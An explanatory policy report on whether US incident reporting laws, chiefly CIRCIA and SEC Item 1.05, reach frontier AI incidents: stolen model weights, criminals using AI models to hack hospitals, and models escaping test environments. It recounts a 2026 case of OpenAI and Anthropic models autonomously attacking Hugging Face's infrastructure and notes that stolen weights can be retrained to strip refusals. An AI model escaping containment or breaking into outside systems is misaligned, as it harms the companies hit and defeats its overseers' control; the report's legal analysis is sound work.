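# Do existing cyber incident reporting laws cover frontier AI incidents and the theft of model weights?

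## Background: three kinds of incident and the parts of a reporting duty

Cyber incident reporting laws require organisations to tell a public authority when someone has broken into their computer systems. Authorities use the reports to warn other likely targets, help the victim and track how attacks change. Legislators wrote most of these laws for operators such as hospitals, banks and power companies, and had in mind attackers who steal personal data or shut down services.

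Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't fit this picture well. Their most valuable asset is a file that an intruder can copy without interrupting the company's operations. Criminals can use their products to attack other organisations. A model can also escape a test environment and break into someone else's network, which few legislators planned for. Whether a government learns of these incidents depends on the wording of each law, especially whom it covers and what damage it counts.

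### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes joined by connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that each of these strengths is a weight. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights are the main product of that spending. Anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that a thief therefore gets the model's capabilities without having to do the research.

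Copying data out of a system without permission is usually called exfiltration, whether an outsider, an employee or a model does it. A developer cannot cancel exfiltrated weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. The best evidence for this comes from "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites can delete such a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. The developer also cannot be sure that a later fix will reach those copies. A thief's private copy is not on a hosting site, so the developer cannot ask a site to delete it.

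Stealing a model's weights also lets the thief escape its safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor how customers use it and block them, but it can't supervise a stolen copy this way. Other safeguards, such as trained refusals, are in the weights themselves, and the thief can undo these refusals with further training on harmful examples. The experts knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had happened, since the public would not notice weights being secretly copied.

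Distillation is another way to acquire a model's abilities, and people often confuse it with theft of the weights. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that in the technique's original form, the "student" model usually learned from the "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible output. Today the word also covers training on ordinary answers and using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

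In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude. The NSA, CISA and the FBI later added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They reported that the requests travelled through the targeted developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies.

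Distillation does not require access to the model's weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that it therefore gets round the defences companies have built against weight theft. Sokhansanj agrees that distillation works this way but objects to calling it "theft", because the distiller never enters the developer's internal systems. On this view, only tricks such as using false accounts to get round a block might amount to computer crime. CNAS counts the use of fraudulent credentials as unauthorised access. The disagreement matters for reporting because many laws require reports of "unauthorised access" or something close to it.

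Stolen weights differ from a distilled model in two further ways. First, a distilled model is an imitation of uncertain quality, whereas a stolen copy is the model itself. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet its models are among China's most powerful. CNAS considers the distillation campaigns a serious strategic threat but concedes that measuring their effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Second, a distiller has to keep querying the developer's model, so the developer can cut off access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced what distillers obtained by around 90 to 99%. Developers have no comparable control over weights that have already been stolen.

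### Three test cases

Three invented cases serve as the test for every law discussed below.

In the *stolen-weights case*, an intruder breaks into a frontier developer's network and copies the weights of its best model. The model stays available to customers throughout. The intruder takes no personal data, and nobody is harmed.

In the *AI-run intrusion case*, a criminal with an account on a commercial AI model uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The model's maker did not intend this and has not itself suffered an intrusion. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

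In the *model-failure case*, a developer is testing a new model in an isolated environment. The model escapes and enters another company's systems, though no human told it to. It causes no physical harm. This case closely resembles a real incident. On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

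### The parts of a reporting duty

A legal duty to report has seven parts: who must report, which events count, how severe they must be, how soon the report is due, who receives it, what it must contain, and what confidentiality applies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study that draws on nine safety-critical industries, analyzes the whole reporting system, so it also covers the policy goal, enforcement, and what happens after a report arrives.

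A covered entity is an organisation that a law requires to report incidents. Laws define covered entities by sector, by size or, for AI, by features of the model. A company outside the definition does not have to report, however serious the event.

The event and its severity are separate parts of the trigger. A law may define "incident" broadly enough to include any unauthorised access but require a report only if the access interrupts a service or exposes personal records. The stolen-weights case meets that definition but not the threshold for reporting.

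The time limit for reporting also has two parts, its length and the moment it starts. Under the EU's AI Act, the length varies with the harm, from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for most other cases (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The starting moment can matter more, because an intruder may be inside a network for months before being detected, and a time limit that runs from detection never starts for a company that does not look for intruders. The European Commission's draft reporting template has separate fields for the start of an incident, its end and its detection.

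The recipient of a report may be a cyber agency, a data protection authority, a sector regulator or an office for AI, and a single statute can send different reports to different recipients. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the AI Act, the recipient depends on whether the reporter provides a high-risk system or a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A cyber agency that receives a report of stolen weights may know a great deal about intrusions but have nobody who can judge how the model could be misused.

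The required contents of a report determine whether it records AI's role in an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has published a common template for AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The template has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing resources. It has a place to record whether the AI system caused the event directly or contributed to it. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's draft requires little about causes at first and leaves root causes to the final report. If a cyber incident form has no field for AI's role, the hospital's break-in may look like any other.

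The confidentiality rules in a reporting duty determine who may read a report and what they may do with it, including whether a regulator can use it against the company that filed it. AI developers have an extra reason to care about these rules, because a government file on how intruders reached frontier weights would be worth stealing. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that incident reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting infrastructure itself.

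### The victim reports

Conventional cyber reporting assumes, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe, that a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and harms the system's operator. The duty to report therefore falls on the operator. This is practical because the operator has the logs, can repair the weakness and is easy to find, while the attacker will not report the incident.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which the same paper uses, defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authority. This definition applies whether the attacker typed the commands, bought the malware or prompted a model. Existing law can therefore cover the AI-run intrusion even if its text doesn't mention AI. The hospital must report the intrusion if it is a covered entity and the damage is severe enough.

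A reporting duty that falls only on victims requires nothing of the model's maker, because the criminal was a customer who abused its service and didn't break into its systems. Yet the maker's records may contain the criminal's prompts, the account details and signs of other targets. The hospital sees only its own side of the intrusion and may never find out that a model was involved. A government could therefore receive a timely, accurate report of the attack that contains nothing about the AI.

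The model-failure case is harder because the developer has two roles. It owns the test system whose isolation failed, so it is the operator of a breached system. It was also running the model that then harmed another company. A victim-based law covers the developer only in the first role, where the damage may be trivial because an internal test environment has no customers to lose service. The serious damage is at the other company, which may have its own duty to report but may not know whose model got in.

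This kind of incident also lacks a malicious actor. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from hostile outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Their reporting scheme is for security incidents. They mention the 2026 cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems, but suggest only that part of the scheme might also work for such events. If specialists designing a reporting form for AI agents treat these cases as peripheral, an older cyber statute is unlikely to focus on them.

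### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually measure a cyber incident by what it does to three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. (Confidentiality in this sense is a property of the hacked system and has nothing to do with the secrecy of the report.)

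A typical ransomware attack on a hospital damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The attackers copy patient records, tamper with the machines and lock the staff out. If an AI-run intrusion causes the same kinds of damage, it will meet almost any reporting threshold.

Stealing model weights damages only confidentiality, because the original file remains unaltered and the service keeps running. If a reporting threshold counts hours of interruption, affected users or exposed personal records, the count will be zero, even though the thief has copied the developer's most valuable asset. Laws can cover the theft if they treat any serious loss of confidentiality as enough to require a report, but not if they in practice measure severity by disruption.

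In the model-failure case, the other company has clearly lost confidentiality, and perhaps integrity if the model changed anything. The developer's position is less clear because all three properties depend on who had permission. The developer had given the model permission to run code inside the test environment, but not to leave it. Whether this amounts to unauthorised access to the developer's own system may depend on whether a statute's wording presupposes an outside intruder.

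### Harm, hazard and near miss

AI policy defines incidents by harm to people and things instead of damage to systems. The OECD based its definitions, in Perset and Aranda (2024), *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The OECD counts near misses, events that could have led to an AI incident but did not, as hazards.

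The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD counts them only as hazards. The database's editors' guide, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), requires only an alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, whether the harm is to people, property or the environment. If the hospital's staff shut the intruder out before anything stops working or any data leaves, the database could record an incident, but the OECD's scheme would class the event as a hazard. If the intrusion does disrupt the hospital, it is an incident under both definitions, because the OECD expressly counts deliberate misuse of an AI system as use.

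Older industries have more settled rules on near misses. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. They also give the main objection to a broad reporting duty, which is that more reports mean more work for companies and for the authorities that must read them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has one assessment criterion for a legal duty to report AI incidents and a separate one for explicit coverage of near misses or precursors.

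The model-failure case may be an AI incident rather than a near miss on the OECD's reading, even though nobody was physically hurt. Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property, so the other company's clean-up costs could qualify. The incident would probably not be "serious", which requires something like a death, serious harm to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

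Of the three kinds of incident, the theft of model weights fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident least well. The victim has certainly lost property, but the definition requires the harm to come from the development, use or malfunction of AI, and a thief can copy the weights without any of these. The theft is better read as a hazard, because the thief's later use of the model could plausibly hurt people. A law that counts only realised harm would therefore require no report until someone had used the copy to cause harm, and by then the link to the theft might be impossible to prove.

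## The text of the US critical infrastructure reporting law (CIRCIA)

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the closest thing the United States has to a general law requiring every hacked company to tell the federal government. Congress had in mind attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Kaseya, in which intruders reached many organisations by compromising one supplier. Dozens of federal reporting requirements already existed, but most covered a single industry, and no agency could see attacks across all industries. CIRCIA directs reports from every critical sector to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps civilian organisations defend their networks.

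The statute sets the deadlines and the protections, but leaves CISA to define by regulation which organisations must report and which incidents count. CISA published its draft regulation, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. CISA had not issued a final version by 10 November 2026, and until it does, no company has to report anything under CIRCIA. Any answer about frontier AI therefore rests on a proposal that may change, though some of its limits come from the statute and CISA cannot remove them.

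### Deadlines, protections and penalties

A covered entity must report a covered incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to require a report on its own. After reporting, it must promptly update CISA when it learns something substantial, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

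The statute protects companies that report. Filing a report does not itself expose the company to liability, and the public cannot obtain the report under freedom of information laws. Federal, state and local authorities may not regulate a company using information they obtained solely through its CIRCIA report, unless the authority has expressly let companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA. The word "solely" limits this protection. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* warns that the protection may fail a company that also has to report the same incident to another regulator, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Voluntary reports get the same protections, so a frontier developer could tell CISA about an incident it doesn't have to report at little risk.

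If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue to enforce the subpoena. CISA can also refer the company for suspension or debarment from federal contracts. The proposal lists no direct fine for failing to report. For a developer with large government contracts, debarment is probably the main threat.

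A company can skip the report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information on a substantially similar timetable, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) points out that CISA's proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that qualifies.

### What counts as a reportable incident

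The proposal defines a "cyber incident" as an occurrence that, "without lawful authority", does actual and not just threatened damage to the security of a computer system, or to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in it. A covered entity has to report only "substantial" incidents, meaning those that lead to at least one of four impacts:

- **Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.** The loss must be substantial.
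- **Safety and resilience.** The incident has a serious impact on the entity's operational systems and processes.
- **Disruption.** The entity cannot carry on its business or industrial operations, or deliver its goods or services. The text sets no level of severity here, but CISA reads one in, so a brief outage would not usually count.
- **Access through a supplier.** Someone gets into the entity's systems, or at its nonpublic information, by compromising its cloud provider, another outside host or service provider, or its supply chain. Here any unauthorised access is enough.

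The attacker's method matters only under the supplier test, which depends on whether the access came through a third party. Congress told CISA to consider how novel or sophisticated an attack was, but CISA left these factors out of the definition, reasoning that a crude method that works is also worth a warning. CISA also rejected several commenters' requests to limit the duty to "critical" systems. Both choices help with AI incidents because a victim does not have to prove that a model was involved, and a developer cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its research servers are not infrastructure.

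CIRCIA does not cover near misses. The usual federal definition of an incident includes events that "imminently" threaten a system, but Congress removed that part for CIRCIA. CISA says, for example, that companies would not have to report blocked phishing messages or failed attempts to gain access. The Department of Homeland Security had recommended a model definition that would also include an incident still under investigation if it "could reasonably lead to" harm. CISA concluded that the statute did not permit this because it requires an impact to have occurred. The final rule therefore cannot cover near misses unless Congress amends the statute.

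### Whether a frontier developer is a covered entity

CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to 316,244 organisations. The text does not mention frontier developers, so a developer has to apply the general test to determine whether it is covered.

1. **Is it an entity?** The word takes in any company or other organisation with legal standing in the United States. An American developer clearly qualifies. Whether the duty reaches foreign companies is one of the points that Fein and colleagues list as unclear.

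2. **Is it in a critical infrastructure sector?** The statute relies on a presidential directive that lists 16 sectors. Artificial intelligence is not one of them, but information technology is. To decide who belongs to a sector, CISA looks at plans that government and industry wrote together around 2015, long before anyone sold a frontier model, and which nobody had updated when CISA wrote its proposal. CISA reads the sectors widely, however. It considers the "overwhelming majority" of entities to be in at least one, and its examples of outsiders are organisations such as law firms, think tanks and advertising firms. A company that sells software and online services to other businesses looks much more like a member of the information technology sector than like any of these. A laboratory that only does research and has no product would have a better argument for being outside.

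3. **Is it large enough, or does it meet a sector criterion?** An entity in a critical sector is covered if it exceeds the government's small-business limit for its industry, which depends on staff or revenue. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on developing one system will exceed any such limit.

On the proposed text, then, an established American frontier developer is very probably a covered entity by size alone.

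Two of the information technology criteria could also cover a frontier AI developer. One covers any entity that knowingly provides information technology products or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. A developer that sells a federal agency access to its model would meet this criterion and would have to report all its substantial incidents, including those that don't affect a federal customer. The other covers makers of software with certain powerful permissions, such as privileged access to computing resources. An AI agent that administers its customers' machines might fit that description, but a chatbot that only returns text probably would not.

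CISA's reasoning also gives some support for covering developers. In explaining how it weighed the risks that Congress told it to consider, CISA wrote that an entity could be covered because it holds "sensitive intellectual property" whose compromise could seriously harm national or economic security. Frontier model weights fit this description well. However, this is only an example in the preamble, and no criterion in the proposed rule is based on intellectual property.

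### Copied weights as a loss of confidentiality

In the stolen-weights case, the service keeps running and nobody's safety is at risk, so the disruption and safety tests do not apply. The developer would have to report under the confidentiality test if the loss is "substantial".

An incident can count even if it involves no personal data. CISA takes its definition of confidentiality from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and that definition expressly includes protecting proprietary information. CISA says that whether a loss is substantial depends on factors such as its type, volume, impact and duration, and that sensitive data or a large number of affected people makes an incident more likely to count. Model weights are highly sensitive, but the number of people affected by their theft would be zero.

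CISA's examples suggest that a developer would have to report the theft of model weights. Its list of likely reportable incidents includes the "intentional exfiltration of sensitive data", whether through compromised identity systems or by an unauthorised download to a flash drive. The flash drive example suggests that theft by an employee counts too. CISA also says that persistent access by an unauthorised outsider would typically be a substantial loss of confidentiality, and that even brief access to privileged credentials could be. An intruder who reaches a frontier developer's best model has probably gained one of these kinds of access before copying anything, so the developer might have to report the intrusion even if it could not prove that the weights had been taken.

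The weak point is that the developer first judges for itself whether an incident is substantial. CISA says its examples indicate how likely an incident is to qualify, but each decision depends on the facts of the case. A developer that didn't want to report a theft could argue that the thief got only an old model, or an encrypted copy without the key. But it would be hard to argue honestly that the theft of a complete, usable copy of the company's best model was insubstantial.

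The developer doesn't need to settle what "substantial" means if the thief got in by compromising the cloud provider that stores the weights, because the supplier test applies to any unauthorised access to nonpublic information. CISA explains that this kind of attack can hit many organisations at once, so even small individual impacts may add up to a national problem.

Distillation is hard to describe as a substantial loss of confidentiality in the developer's internal systems, because the distiller need not enter them. The proposal's separate definition of "cybersecurity threat" excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. That definition does not determine what companies must report, but it suggests that CISA would not regard a breach of those terms alone as an attack.

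A report on stolen weights would have to state which categories of information the thief took. The proposed text does not list the categories, so CISA would learn that a frontier model had been stolen only if the developer said so. The developer would also have to describe the weaknesses the thief exploited and the defences it had in place.

### The hospital reports, the model's maker does not

The proposal covers hospitals with 100 or more beds and "critical access" hospitals, which are small rural hospitals that are often the only source of emergency care nearby. Other hospitals may be covered if they exceed the small-business limit. CISA could not enforce the reporting duty against a hospital that is part of a state or local government, because Congress ruled out enforcement against those governments.

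If the criminal in the AI-run intrusion case encrypts a core system or takes patient records in bulk, a covered hospital must report the incident, even if it does not know how the attack happened. If its staff stop the intruder before there is any real impact, the hospital does not have to report, whatever role the AI played.

The report must describe the attacker's tactics and techniques, include any malicious software the hospital has kept, and give any information that could identify the attacker. The listed items do not include whether the attacker used AI. A hospital that knew could mention it under tactics, or in the text box that CISA plans for additional information, but hospitals will often not know. CISA could add a direct question fairly easily, because the proposal also requires "any other data or information" requested on the online form.

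The model's maker does not have to report the AI-run intrusion. CISA considered a related situation, in which an attack on a service provider harms the provider's customers, and wrote that the duty to report falls "solely on the covered entity that the incident impacts" severely enough to meet the tests. The provider must report only if it is covered and is itself substantially affected. The maker's connection to the victim is weaker than the provider's, because the hospital was not the maker's customer and nobody compromised the maker's systems.

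The developer could report voluntarily, but CIRCIA gives companies no new permission to disclose customers' communications. The Stored Communications Act, an older privacy law, still restricts what public providers of communication and remote computing services may disclose. The developer would have to check whether that act applies to its service before sending CISA the criminal's prompts.

### A model that leaves its test environment

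In the model-failure case, the company whose systems the model entered must report, much like the hospital, if it is a covered entity and the impact is substantial. Access alone is enough only if it came through a supplier, but persistent access or access to privileged credentials would usually count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The report would have to identify whoever the company reasonably believes was responsible, but the company may not know that this was an AI developer.

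The developer does not have to report the harm its model did to the other company, and neither does the maker of the criminal's tool, because the statute defines a covered incident as one "experienced by a covered entity". CISA says a provider could have a reportable incident of its own if the harm to its customers amounted to a substantial disruption of its business. But that example assumes that someone had compromised the provider, so it does not easily apply to a developer whose model attacked an unrelated company.

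A developer's duty to report would therefore have to arise from what happened inside its own network, and would depend on whether the model acted "without lawful authority". The proposal does not define that phrase. CISA's most direct comment on it is that a government search under a warrant is lawful and so is not an incident, which does little to clarify how the phrase applies to an AI model.

There is a good case that the model lacked authority, because the developer had not allowed it to leave the test environment. The definition requires only an "occurrence", which need not involve a human attacker, and CISA applies the confidentiality, safety and disruption tests "regardless of cause". CISA also discusses the case of an employee who gets administrative access without permission because of a gap in the company's controls, and says that this could be a substantial incident if the impact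 is large enough. The case of a model that finds a gap in its test environment is very similar.

The case against coverage rests on a statutory exclusion for incidents "perpetrated in good faith by an entity in response to a specific request" from the system's owner or operator. One of CISA's examples is an authorised penetration test (hired experts attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that accidentally causes real damage. A safety evaluation that gets out of hand is similar. The outside evaluators who ran it could be the "entity" acting in good faith, but the model could not, because CISA says elsewhere that software is not an entity. The exclusion fits a developer's own staff less well, because it seems to be written for cases where one party makes a request and another carries it out.

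The developer could also try to extend the exclusion to the other company. CISA says that if a cloud provider authorises a test on its own systems and the test disrupts a customer's service, neither has to report. This argument looks weak because the cloud customer relied on a system that the provider owned and had permission to test, while in the model-failure case the model entered another company's system without that company requesting a test.

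The better reading is probably that the model had no lawful authority once it left the test environment. But the developer would be deciding this itself, under time pressure and with an obvious interest in the answer. CISA's rule on uncertainty makes the problem worse. A company that does not know the cause of an incident must report if it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority. Once it knows the cause for certain, it must report only if authority was lacking. So a developer that sees strange traffic and suspects a foreign intruder clearly must report. If it traces the traffic to its own model within the 72 hours, it can argue that it no longer has to report, although the incident may now interest the government more.

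Even if the model lacked authority, its escape is reportable only if the developer suffered a substantial impact, and an escape from a test machine may cause none. If the model took privileged credentials while escaping, or copied its own weights to an outside server, that could be a substantial loss of confidentiality. A developer that shut down much of its research network to contain the model might also meet the disruption test, because CISA says that a company that shuts down its own systems to contain a malicious incident has still suffered a reportable disruption. That reasoning still requires the escape to count as a cyber incident.

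### The objection that the rule is too broad

Many companies think the proposal would already require too much. CISA held a series of public town halls on it in June 2026, which Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, summarised. Numerous speakers wanted fewer covered entities, and many wanted CISA to drop the size criterion. Several said that the definition of a reportable incident would lead companies to report too much and inundate CISA with low-value information. This objection deserves an answer even from people who want more reporting on AI, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss one about a stolen frontier model.

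CISA did not promise to narrow anything. Its officials repeatedly asked the speakers for specific wording, examples and objective criteria.

CISA gave its fullest answer in the 2024 proposal, which argued that Congress had already set the threshold for incidents high enough to exclude routine ones, and that CISA needed reports from many kinds of organisation to spot trends and warn others. Since the statute limits which incidents CISA can ask about, CISA chose to define covered entities broadly. It expected 210,525 reports over an analysis period ending in 2033, or about two for every three covered entities over the whole period, which does not look overwhelming. That forecast assumes that companies report only what the rule requires. The speakers' best point is that lawyers who are unsure what "substantial" means may well tell their clients to report anything doubtful.

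A clearer definition of "substantial" could improve reporting of frontier AI incidents if it named the theft of highly sensitive intellectual property, but could weaken reporting if it counted only outages or affected people. Dropping the size criterion, the other proposed cut, would remove the simplest way for a developer to be covered. Developers that sell to the federal government would still be covered, but others might not be, even though their weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

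Speakers also objected to duplicate reports. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CISA agreed to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

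Some speakers warned that CISA would be gathering details of many companies' defences and unfixed weaknesses in one place. CISA acknowledged the risk and invited suggestions for reducing what reports must include. Frontier developers have good reason to want such cuts, but if CISA removes questions about the attacker's methods or the type of data taken, the reports it receives will contain even less about AI.

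### Where the rule stands, and the voluntary form

CISA was due to finish the rule by October 2025. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the delay partly to scheduling problems connected with a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA also missed its later target of September 2026, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The draft is not public. A 6 October note from the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, says it is unclear how much CISA changed the proposal in response to comments.

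The review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A frontier developer whose model weights were stolen in November 2026 would have had no duty to tell CISA, though securities law or a government contract might have required it to tell someone else.

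It could have used CISA's voluntary form, which the agency revised on 9 November. In the new version, CISA asks reporters whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. It also asks them to describe what they saw using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. CISA hopes more consistent answers will help it link incidents that would otherwise look separate.

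None of the questions Mascellino describes is about AI. A hospital could report an AI-run intrusion as hacking, and CISA would have no standard answer it could use to count such intrusions. A model leaving its test environment fits none of the four categories well. "Insider threat" is perhaps the closest, but an analyst would take that label to mean an employee. CISA did not say in its announcement whether it will use this form for mandatory reports once the CIRCIA rule takes effect.

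## The text of other US duties that can reach an AI company

Until CISA's rule takes effect, a frontier developer's duties to report incidents come from laws and contracts that were not written with AI in mind. A developer with listed shares must tell its investors about serious incidents. If it sells to the government, its contracts may require it to report incidents, and if it holds personal records, it must notify the people whose records are breached.

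| Duty | Who must report | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that file reports with the SEC | A cybersecurity incident that the company finds material | Four business days from that finding | The public |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Defence contractors whose contracts contain the clause | A cyber incident affecting covered defence information or a system that holds it | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense |
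| FedRAMP incident rules | Cloud providers with a federal security authorisation | A suspected or confirmed incident affecting the authorised service or its data | One hour from identification | Customer agencies, FedRAMP and, for attacks, CISA |
| California Civil Code 1798.82 | Businesses operating in California that hold personal information | Unauthorised acquisition of residents' unencrypted personal information | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents, and the Attorney General if there are more than 500 |

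### Which developers securities law covers

The SEC (2023) created Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 applies to companies that file reports with the SEC, usually because they have sold shares to the public. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been in this group for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, joined when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic joined when it began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

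OpenAI is still private. It announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Its finance chief told staff in August that it would be public in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026), and its president said in November that it expected to be ready for an offering in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). A confidential draft does not bring a company under Item 1.05, so OpenAI would have no duty to file an 8-K if someone stole its weights today.

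The SEC's investor advisory committee warned that companies about to go public may face heightened cyber risks. It wanted the new annual cyber risk disclosures to appear in the registration statements that these companies file before selling shares. The SEC declined, to limit the burden on companies, but reminded them to consider whether past incidents are material when they write those statements. OpenAI might therefore disclose a theft in its prospectus, perhaps many months after it happened.

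Foreign companies listed in the United States use a different form, 6-K, which also covers material cybersecurity incidents.

### Whether stolen weights are material

The definition of a "cybersecurity incident" is easy to meet. eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, the government's online text of the regulation, defines it as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or conducted through a company's information systems. The occurrence must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. An intruder who copies a developer's model weights has plainly caused such an incident. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by keeping its weights on a rented cloud.

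The company must disclose the incident only if it is material. The SEC kept the ordinary securities-law test, which asks whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the information important in an investment decision, or whether it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. Some commenters asked for a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue, but the SEC refused because an incident can be material without crossing any financial threshold. A theft of model weights could therefore be material even if it crossed no such threshold.

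The SEC also discussed a very similar case, the theft of a company's intellectual property. It wrote that the company may suffer no immediate harm but may foresee harm as the thief sells the information to others, so it can judge the theft to be material before the harm occurs. The SEC's examples of material impact include damage to a company's competitiveness or reputation, and likely lawsuits or regulatory investigations.

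Anthropic sells access to its models, and a rival that stole its best one could sell the same model, so the theft would very probably be material. Anthropic could argue that few customers would openly buy a stolen model, or that it was about to release a better one. The second argument has some force because AI models become outdated within months. But it would be a poor reason not to disclose the theft, because the SEC told companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

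Materiality is less clear for Alphabet or Microsoft, which earn much of their money elsewhere. Their shareholders might reasonably regard the loss of one model as a modest setback. Whether a theft requires disclosure could therefore depend on how much else the owner sells, even when the danger to the public is the same. Harm to outsiders counts toward materiality only through its effect on the company. If a thief used the weights to attack hospitals, the attacks would matter under Item 1.05 because of the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow.

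It is less clear whether distillation qualifies. Thousands of fraudulent accounts could count as a "series of related" unauthorised occurrences, and the lost competitive advantage could be material. But the distiller receives only answers that the service is built to give out, so it is hard to say which confidential information the accounts jeopardise.

### A clock that starts with the company's own judgement

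The four business days start when the company determines that the incident is material. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but it has no fixed deadline for doing so, so a developer could investigate for weeks and still file on time.

The SEC gave examples of what it would consider unreasonable delay in deciding whether an incident is material. A board committee may not put off its meeting past the normal time, and a company may not rewrite its incident procedures to give itself longer. An unfinished investigation does not excuse waiting either. When an incident affects what a company considers its "crown jewels", which for an AI developer would obviously include frontier model weights, the company may know enough to decide before it knows everything. A developer that knows someone has copied its best model would struggle to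 justify a long wait, but one that has seen only odd traffic on the server holding the model could justify waiting longer.

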